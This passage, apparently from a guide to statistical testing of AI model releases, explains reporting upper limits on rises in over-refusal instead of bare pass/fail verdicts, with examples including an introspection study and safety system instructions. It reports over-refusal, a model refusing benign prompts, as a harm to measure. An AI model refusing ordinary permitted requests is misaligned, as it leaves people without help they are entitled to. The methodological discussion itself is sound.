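If nobody can agree on a margin, the developer could report the smallest margin the patch would have passed, which is the upper end of the interval. In the worked release test, the patch failed with a 1-point margin because its interval reached 1.1 points. The developer could publish "the rise in over-refusal is below 1.1 points" and let each customer decide whether that is acceptable, since a games company might tolerate a larger rise than a hospital would.

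*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether language models can detect when someone alters their internal workings. The models scored 50.07% on a scale where 50% is guessing. Ferrara reports that any advantage over guessing is below 0.15 points, rather than reporting only "no significant difference". A positive control, a model trained to detect such changes, scored almost 100%.

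Reporting a limit avoids an arbitrary distinction between 0.99 and 1.01 points. It also lets readers see when a margin was too generous. For example, no interval in Müller and colleagues' comparisons of content and speakers extended more than about 1.7 points from zero, so their data would have supported a margin slightly smaller than 2, but not a margin of 1.

However, the limit can't replace an acceptance criterion. A developer who sees a limit of 1.1 and then declares 1.1 acceptable is using a rule that every patch would pass. For much the same reason, Singh withdrew an analysis that had treated reported losses as margins. The limit also depends on both the damage and the size of the test. A harmless patch tested on 300 prompts may get a worse limit than a damaging one tested on 30,000, so readers also need the estimate and the number of prompts. If the developer reports only the best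 of twenty candidates, that candidate's limit will be too optimistic.

The developer can avoid these problems by setting a margin in advance, applying it, and publishing the limit alongside the verdict, both overall and for each group. For the system instructions that Claude.ai adds to Fable 5.1, the limit would be about 0.4 points across all benign prompts and about 0.8 points for questions about suicide and self-harm.
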